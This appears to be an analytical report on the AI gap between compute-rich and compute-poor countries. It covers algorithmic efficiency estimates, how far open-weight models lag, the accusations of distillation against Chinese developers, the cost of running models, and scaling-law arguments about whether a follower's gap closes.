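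The formula doesn't fit DeepSeek's R1 very well. R1 came a little over four months after OpenAI's o1, and at a compute ratio of 7:1, a lag that short would require efficiency to improve more than 200-fold a year. More probably, the training runs differed in compute by much less than the countries' chip stocks do, or DeepSeek used distillation. The national ratio is therefore only a rough guide to R.

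### Estimates of the yearly gain

The 2.8 figure comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Newer estimates that include some later stages are mostly higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of extra compute, they estimated how much ability extra compute adds when methods stay the same, using three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls 6-fold a year. But the first two Llama generations give estimates of 5-fold and 4-fold, while the third gives 20-fold, and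 the researchers can't explain the difference.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, uses a more direct method. For each level of ability, it tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach it. The median fall in this amount is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The paper's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

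The results for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which is a good reason to distrust the average. The 30,000-fold figure is measured from xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for its ability. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the full version of the analysis, acknowledges that Anthropic released a comparable model about a week later that had probably used far less compute. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Newer models may also score better because their developers trained them for the tests or because they do more computation while answering.

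Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. That lower figure mainly describes how efficiently developers can run models, so it is less useful for calculating when a follower can train one.

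| Estimate | Yearly gain (g) | Wait at 7:1 | Wait at 25:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, mainly for running models | 2.5 | 2.1 years | 3.5 years |
| Older estimate, pre-training only | 2.8 | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |
| MIRI, overall guess for catching up | 20 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The higher figures are probably closer to what a follower experiences, because a follower can train on the leader's outputs and knows from the start that the ability is achievable. Ho and colleagues leave out distilled models because they want to measure progress in methods, while MIRI includes them because it wants to know how fast others catch up. For a follower that can query the leader's models, a gain of 6-fold to 20-fold a year seems reasonable, which means a wait of between eight months and just over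 a year at 7:1. The wait would probably be longer if American companies managed to block distillation.

Faster efficiency gains would bring today's abilities within the follower's budget sooner, but they would also make it more likely that the leader's automated research keeps accelerating. Tadepalli finds that the speed of these gains is the largest unknown in whether such acceleration could continue on a fixed stock of chips.

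### Frontier models and small models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to divide the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, among training compute, methods shared across the field, each developer's own techniques, and factors particular to each model.

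At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model was Meta's Llama 2 70B in the earliest part of the data and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the latest, which used an estimated 5,000 times as much training compute. This exaggerates how fast frontier compute grew, because OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 before Llama 2. If GPT-4 used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Davidson assumed, training compute rose about 130-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. That is still far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods between early 2023 and late 2024.

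Better methods mattered much more for small models. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 15 percent, after correcting for lucky guesses, in January 2023. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later passed that score with a fiftieth of the compute. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. These compute figures include only the final model's training. Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking and retraining a larger model, so a developer starting from nothing would have needed more compute.

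Mertens and colleagues infer that companies and countries are unlikely to keep a lead at the frontier without better access to compute. This fits the performance effect, but their main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which were becoming the frontier when its data ended. Epoch AI credits early reasoning models with roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency on some tests. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten excluded reasoning models, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale, though compute was still the largest factor.

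### The falling price of running a model

A follower also needs enough chips to run a model once it has one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tracked the cost of reaching given scores on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculated cost by multiplying the tokens each model used by the price per token, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

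Some of that decline came from cheaper hardware and from companies cutting their profit margins. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can host and which therefore sell close to cost, and divided out the improvement in hardware. The remaining decline was about 3-fold a year. At this rate, in 1.8 years a country with a seventh of the leader's chips could run as many copies of today's best model as the leader can run now.

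However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. When they held the cost constant, scores on graduate-level science questions improved only about half as fast. A country short of chips can therefore get the abilities of older frontier models with little compute, but each new frontier model takes up more of its chips. How much that matters depends on whether the older abilities are good enough for most work.

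### Gains that appear only at large scale

The delay formula assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some of the most important methods don't. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time, and most had saved less than half of the compute. The improvements they tested made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM, whereas the 2024 study estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold by 2023.

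They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over the LSTM as compute grew. Extrapolating to the size of training runs in 2023, they got a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. They attribute 88 percent of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more at larger scale.

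In very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. Compared with the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculated at a much larger scale, this implies that the benefit grows about 2.3-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. A developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would therefore get about half the leader's benefit, and one with a thousandth would get about a twelfth. This is a serious problem for a university or a small country, but it matters less for China's leading developers, who already train on a large scale. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost 300 times the compute at which the 3,360-fold gain was calculated.

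Epoch AI cautions that the experiments went up to only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for 2023 involve a huge extrapolation. The experiments also don't test better data directly, and data may have mattered more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a small-scale test comparing the improvements in models and in training data between 2019 and 2025. On what they call the naive reading of their result, better data accounts for most of the progress in pre-training up to 2024. Followers can share in some of that progress because several of the best training datasets are open to anyone.

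*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected their compute to keep growing. If their compute stopped growing for years, they might look for methods that work better in small runs. The historical pattern would then be a poor guide to what a country under lasting denial could discover.

### Secret methods and expensive experiments

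OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected the best methods to spread mainly through leaks, employees changing jobs, and other developers inventing them independently. In the delay formula, the time a method takes to spread adds directly to the wait.

The follower could try to find the methods itself, but this takes compute too. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method can also fail at small scale and work at large scale, so a developer limited to small experiments may discard it. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2.

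Developers that copy a leader can avoid much of this experimentation because they learn what worked without repeating the leader's failed experiments. Once OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning training worked, other developers knew it was worth using scarce chips on, even without knowing the exact method. A shortage of compute for experiments is therefore much worse for a country that wants to lead than for one content to stay a year behind.

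### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

Mertens and colleagues' results give little support to the common claim that DeepSeek learned to do more with less because export controls kept it short of chips. They estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as a typical small developer. This difference isn't statistically significant, and it is the smallest among the ten major developers they studied. Microsoft, which has plenty of chips, got 60 times as much, probably in part because it specialised in small models. By the same method, the figure for Alibaba's Qwen models is about 7 times, so the Chinese companies don't form a consistent group either.

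DeepSeek does better in MIRI's data, which include reasoning models. When it released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, no other model in the data had matched its score with less compute. DeepSeek may have improved after the period that Mertens and colleagues studied, or its advantage may lie in reasoning, which they didn't measure. Neither analysis can show whether the chip shortage caused any advantage, since DeepSeek also had talented engineers and could learn from earlier American models.

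Scarcity can also push research in the wrong direction. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, an older forum post, argued that researchers without enough compute spend their time on small tweaks of no lasting value, because most real advances come from trial and error that takes more compute than they have. This is probably too pessimistic about a company with tens of thousands of chips. The argument applies better to countries with almost no chips, none of which has produced a company comparable to DeepSeek.

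Even a real efficiency advantage helps the follower catch up only while the leader lacks it. If DeepSeek alone could get 2.3 times as much from each chip as its American rivals, a 7:1 disadvantage would shrink to about 3:1, and at the older rate of progress the wait would fall from 1.9 years to 1.1. But DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and if American companies use them too, the effective ratio returns to 7:1.

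## Do open-weight models keep compute-poor countries near the frontier?

A country that can't afford to train a leading model can download one that someone else trained. The developer pays for the chips, staff and failed experiments, then publishes the weights. Anyone can run them, or train them further on a local language or a country's own court records. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer can't change or withdraw an open-weight model already in use. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off its closed models Fable and Mythos for everyone.

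China differs from other compute-poor countries because its firms train most of the leading open-weight models. Almost everyone else depends on what those firms and a few American ones choose to publish.

### How far behind the open models are

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on its Capabilities Index. It estimates that the average gap since January 2026 has been four months, or 8 index points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

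Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model so far, on 4 November 2026. Its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. The lag had been 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

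An open model's lag behind the frontier is shortest on release day. It then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If each open model starts two months behind and is replaced after four months, users experience a lag of two to six months, or four on average.

K3.1 Pro's rank slipped just as quickly. When Moonshot began selling access in October, the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that this was two points above Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and three below Claude Opus 5.5. American companies then released new flagships. By early December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

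The estimated lag of open models depends more on the choice of test than on the choice of index. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were four to six months behind the frontier on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, because its questions and many similar ones are online.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 on a public test but trailed it on an unpublished one, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On GPQA Diamond, the public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 percent. On PortBench, the unpublished test, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2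 scored 41.7 percent, Opus 4.8 60.7 percent and GPT-5.5 78 percent. Part of the contrast arises because GPQA has become too easy to separate good models, but a government choosing a model for its own software would still learn more from PortBench.

Private tests may also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run open models through hosting companies, whose setups sometimes have subtle faults, and some developers of closed models have had access to supposedly private questions. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. The lag seems to be around six months for demanding work and three or four months for the kinds of task that public benchmarks cover.

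### Whether the lag is growing

On 17 benchmarks, open models' lag behind the frontier was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that the lag narrowed in cybersecurity, where open models trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months, also for cybersecurity.

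*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A closed developer finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. The paper estimates that open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which it treats as the start of the era of AI agents. It concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era, but it covers only three eras, and the researchers chose the benchmarks for each. It also measures how long open models take to match the *first* model of an era, and by then the closed developers have released better ones.

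Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, saw open models lagging by a steady six months or so and expected a lag of six to nine months to remain the norm. Lambert, who builds open models, had expected the lag to grow because American laboratories have so much more compute. The evidence shows no clear trend since early 2025, and the estimates differ from each other by more than any of them has changed.

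### How a lag of months fits with a tenfold compute gap

DeepSeek apparently trained R1 with far less compute than OpenAI used for o1. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho cites estimates of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and, much more speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If the gap really was that large, R1 appeared too soon after o1 for ordinary gains in efficiency to explain it.

Similarly, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative too.

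Compute-poor countries may stay near the frontier partly because large differences in compute produce modest differences in ability. Lambert suggests performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. If the frontier moves up by that amount every few months, a developer with a tenth of the compute is only a few months behind.

Followers also copy leaders. Ho cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months from limited public information. But a late entrant must still do its own training run, which might take three months. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights. Ho doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap.

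Ho thinks distillation helps more. Distillation originally meant training a small model to match a larger one's probabilities for each next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term now covers training on any text from a stronger model. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. After paying for each difficult answer once, they could reuse it without limit.

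Distillation takes little data. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Ho estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. He concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

A distilled model also has to be fairly large to perform well. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that a model which only imitates another's behaviour gets much worse as tasks get longer, because a small mistake puts it in a situation its examples never covered, where it is likely to make another. Developers deal with this through reinforcement learning, in which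 a model practises tasks and learns from its own successes and failures, but they need their own compute to do it.

### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused those three firms, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The firms allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", resellers that get around American companies' regional restrictions. The three US agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development work.

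Some details in the advisory don't support so strong a claim. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither can have contributed to the R1 that DeepSeek published in January 2025, though DeepSeek may have used both for later models. The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so the data could have affected only the last weeks of training. Those weeks may still have mattered a lot for Kimi K3's scores.

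China's commerce ministry replied the next day. A spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials had said at a July meeting in Chengdu that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but had made no firm commitment.

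An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Ho's estimate falls between these positions. If distillation cuts the necessary compute threefold and the gap is tenfold, it covers a little under half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, so it could be the largest single factor without explaining most of the gap.

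### Would the lag widen without distillation?

The waiting-time formula for efficiency gains gives a rough estimate of the delay. If a follower loses a threefold saving in compute and algorithms become six times as efficient each year, it waits about seven months longer for each new ability, so a four-month lag would become eleven months.

That is probably near the upper end. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to training data from Claude and GPT would set Chinese developers back only temporarily, because Chinese data companies would supply a replacement. It also predicts that independent laboratories would suffer most, since large technology companies have data from their own products. Moonshot and Z.ai, which published the strongest open-weight models of 2026, are both independent, so the setback could affect countries that rely on open models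 more than it affects Chinese AI as a whole.

Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that developers increasingly use strong open models as teachers, which reduces their need for American ones. This would help weaker open-model developers catch up with the best one, but it wouldn't do much for the best one, which would have no stronger open model to use as a teacher.

Distillation is unlikely to stop completely. The agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital expects such measures to make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it. American companies could hinder distillation more by restricting their best models to selected customers, but that would also reduce their sales.

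AI developers already keep some models internal for months before releasing them. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, and they guess that the gap was 114 days for the model behind Fable 5. If Anthropic had also held Fable 5.1 for 114 days, K3.1 Pro would have been about six months behind Anthropic's internal work rather than two. Moonshot probably had K3.1 Pro for a while before releasing it too, so the true difference may be smaller. The internal lead doesn't directly affect a country that relies on open models, but that country may be surprised by how much the next public models can do.

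### Why companies give models away, and why they stop

Giving away a trained model makes commercial sense only in some circumstances. For a young Chinese company, a free model that nearly matches the frontier attracts users and investors. Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) describes the story of keeping up with the frontier as crucial to these companies' fundraising. Z.ai, for example, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI put its market value at $65 billion in July 2026.

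A company with paying customers has a reason to keep its best model closed. Alibaba built its reputation on open Qwen models, but launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing the weights. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for twelve days before releasing its weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by early 2026 Meta was planning to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. Baidu moved in the other direction, giving up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1.

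Lambert expects some Chinese open-model developers to run into funding trouble as early as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. Judging by K3.1 Pro, this hasn't reached Moonshot yet.

Beijing's interests also support open release for now. Chinese models used by other countries' ministries and companies give China influence, and its commerce ministry presents them as a way of sharing AI with countries that the United States would exclude. But Beijing could restrict releases if it decided that they helped rivals or endangered security. Developers can also leave out particular skills. The Next Web reported that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test. Countries therefore can't count on getting military abilities from free models.

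If Chinese releases stopped, American ones would partly replace them. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier, so Chinese releases currently keep users of open models about three months closer to the frontier than American ones would. Models already published would remain available, but if no new ones appeared, the lag would grow by a month each month.

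### The chips needed to run a free model

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), which take up 3,000 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 38 H100s, plus a few more for the text that users are working on. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would halve the number of chips needed, probably with some loss of quality. A machine of this size costs a few million dollars, which almost any government could afford but most small firms could not.

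凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. This makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests, but only for an operator with enough users to keep the hardware busy. At a tenth of their rated speed, 40 H100s could produce around 38,000 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* measured 77 tokens a second for one user, so they could serve about 500 people at once at that speed.

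That is plenty for a ministry, but if 1 percent of a country of 20 million people used the model at the same time, they would need 400 such machines, with 16,000 H100s in total. Agents would add to the demand because they can work all day without waiting for a person to type. K3.1 Pro is also unusually wordy, using 150 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with a median of 87 million.

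Smaller models need far less computing power to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a single consumer graphics card matched the benchmark scores of frontier models released up to a year earlier. A school can therefore run one on a good gaming computer. Small models tend to know fewer facts, so they may perform worse on tasks the benchmarks don't cover.

### What a country with few chips gains

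Lower prices are the easiest benefit of open-weight models to measure. AISI compared costs on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair could always solve. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The newer Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These are advertised prices, which may differ from the cost of the compute, but saving half or more matters a great deal where wages are low.

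Many companies already find open models good enough to use in volume. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts them, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March. Lambert expects open models to do well in repetitive work such as processing forms, where a customer can test one task thoroughly and then leave the model alone. He thinks closed models will keep their advantage as assistants to professionals, who bring them new problems every day. In line with this, Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

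Lambert also expects governments to turn to open models as their first step towards AI they control. They can inspect the model, keep their data in the country and train local engineers on it. But doing so doesn't teach them how to build the next model, and they must wait for Moonshot, Amazon or another developer to publish it.

A country with no suitable chips can still rent them abroad and run an open model there. If the data centre's owner cuts it off, the country can move the same weights to another data centre. It then depends on the market for chips rather than on a particular AI company, and that market gives it more suppliers to choose from unless the United States restricts them all.

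## Do diminishing returns make good-enough AI available to everyone?

A country that relies on open-weight models stays some months behind the frontier. Its disadvantage depends on how much better each new frontier model is at the jobs people want done. If extra compute brings smaller and smaller improvements, a follower could stay behind forever and lose very little. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) expect models' abilities to converge for this reason, even if the biggest developers' budgets grow exponentially while everyone else's stay the same.

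### A gap that peaks and then shrinks

Their argument starts from a scaling law, an equation that describes how models improved with compute in past training runs:

L = A C^(−α) + L₀

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word in a text, and C is its training compute. L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The paper sets A at 1,070, α at 0.155 and L₀ at 1.7. With these values, doubling the compute removes only about 10 percent of the loss above L₀.

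Now suppose two developers each start with a training budget of $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The follower's budget never changes, while the leader's grows 3.57-fold a year. Both get 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year from better hardware, and better algorithms multiply the value of that computing by another 2.8. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. After t years, the gap in loss is:

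gap = A C₀^(−α) × (3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt))

C₀ is the compute they both start with. The gap opens at first because the leader improves faster. It closes later because the leader has almost no loss left to remove, while the follower still has plenty. The peak comes when the gap stops growing, which happens at:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α × ln 3.57) = ln(2.64 / 1.37) / (0.155 × 1.27) ≈ 3.3 years

| Years since the budgets diverged | Ratio of budgets | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
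|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 13:1 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | about 70:1 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about 340,000:1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The leader couldn't sustain this growth in investment for long, because after twenty years a single training run would cost about $110 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. But Gundlach and colleagues find that the result changes little if investment stops growing after five years, because by then extra compute helps the leader so little.

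The exponent α matters more. With the value from an older scaling law, 0.057, the gap takes about ten years to peak. A lead that grew for ten years would be durable by most standards, even if it shrank afterwards.

A follower that only wants to run models catches up sooner. The paper estimates that the size of the largest model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year. Before long the follower can afford to run the best existing model, and if the model's owner allows this, the gap closes completely.

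The evidence on actual models is mixed. Scores for the best models overall and the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens converged quickly. The gap between models of a fixed size and the best models seemed to be constant or growing, but the researchers call this comparison inconclusive because size is a poor guide to training compute.

They are also unsure whether their model applies to newer training methods. Loss measures how well a model imitates human text, and that imitation can improve only up to a limit. A model that learns by trial and error, or from data it generates itself, can pick up skills that the text doesn't contain. Models with similar average losses can also differ greatly in ability. Few words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, for instance, so a model could be very bad at arithmetic and still have a low loss.

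### What compute denial changes

The follower in this model has a fixed budget but can freely buy the newest chips. China's situation is nearly the reverse, because its spending has recently grown about as fast as America's but it can't buy the best chips.

If both countries' compute grows at the same rate, keeping the ratio at 7:1, the follower's loss above the floor stays 35 percent higher than the leader's (7^0.155 ≈ 1.35). As both losses fall, the gap between them shrinks from the start.

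Losing access to new chips takes away part of the hardware gain that the paper treats as shared. If the fixed-budget follower got no hardware gain, the gap would peak after 3.8 years instead of 3.3, and the peak would be about 40 percent larger. After ten years, the gap would be 0.16 instead of 0.09. Assuming no gain overstates China's loss because Chinese chips are improving too.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6-fold and calculate that looser rules could cut it to 3.54-fold. If a country had as many chips as the leader but could only get the weaker kind, the scaling law implies that its loss above the floor would be 63 percent higher than the leader's under the tighter rules and 22 percent higher under the looser ones. Even very strict controls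 therefore have a fairly modest effect on loss if the country can get enough of the weaker chips.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

However, buyers don't choose a model for its loss. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the follower catches up depends on how we measure ability. Three of the five researchers also wrote the earlier paper, so the new one partly corrects their own work.

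A measure is called "meek" if the gap between the leader and the follower eventually falls to zero, even though the leader's compute grows exponentially faster than the follower's. If the gap never closes, the measure is "mighty". Every measure with a ceiling is meek. For example, a test score can't go above 100 percent, so once the leader is close to that, the follower can only narrow the gap.

A measure without a ceiling can be meek too, but only if it grows extremely slowly. If P(C) is the ability that a developer gets from compute C, the gap closes if and only if:

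P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

For the gap between leader and follower to close, ability must grow more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. The proof also assumes that the growth settles into a regular pattern. Suppose the leader's compute grows as bᵗ and the follower's as aᵗ. The logarithms, t log b and t log a, have a constant ratio. Taking logarithms again turns that ratio into a constant difference, so ability that grows exactly as fast as log log C leaves a permanent gap.

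Hardly any measure in common use grows as slowly as log log C. To raise it by 0.7, a developer would have to increase training compute from 10²⁵ FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4's training run, to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

The gap between two developers in the same ability can often shrink by one measure and grow by another. Suppose a model has to get every token of an answer right. Its error rate is then roughly proportional to its loss above the floor, as long as errors are rare. Halving the error rate therefore means halving that loss, which takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90 times as much compute. As both developers improve, the gap in their share of correct answers closes because both approach 100 percent, but the leader's advantage keeps growing if we count how many times each has halved its error rate.

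Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. The other wants to give the agent the longest possible task at a tolerable risk of failure. The first engineer will gradually stop caring which model she uses, because the code can't be right more than 100% of the time. The second will always want the bigger model, because there is no limit to how long a task can be.

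They illustrate this with METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can do, where length means the time a human would need. They assume that the leader and a follower with a fixed budget both start from GPT-4 in March 2023. Their formulas give these results:

| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task the leader completes half the time | 37 hours | 14,000 hours |
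| Longest task the follower completes half the time | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |
| Leader's success rate on four-hour tasks | 87% | 99.9% |
| Follower's success rate on four-hour tasks | 41% | 92% |

After ten years, the follower is only 8 points behind on four-hour tasks. But the leader can delegate projects to AI that would take a person about seven working years, while the follower's limit is less than two weeks. The researchers describe these as stylised estimates rather than forecasts.

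A follower would do much better if the leader's compute stayed at seven times its own. The length of the tasks an AI can complete is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate, so the leader's longest tasks would remain about 35 percent longer than the follower's, however much both improved. On this measure, the American lead over China could be permanent but small, unless the ratio of American to Chinese chips grew.

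The theorem also doesn't establish how soon a gap closes. The follower catches up on meek measures if at least some progress in hardware and algorithms reaches it, but this could take decades if leaders keep most of their methods secret. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls can only delay a rival where a capability has a ceiling, but can sustain a lasting gap where it doesn't.

### Where good enough is enough

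Translation probably has a low ceiling, because once a model translates a contract or a medicine label correctly, a more capable model can't do much better. The same goes for tutoring from a school syllabus. A pupil learning fractions needs clear and correct explanations, and gains nothing from a tutor that can also prove new theorems.

Buyers' behaviour offers some evidence. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly a frontier model loses its share of each kind of work as newer models arrive on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of models by changing one line of code. The model's share halves in nine weeks in programming, 19 in finance, 22 in legal work and 38 in health, while in translation there is no measurable decline.

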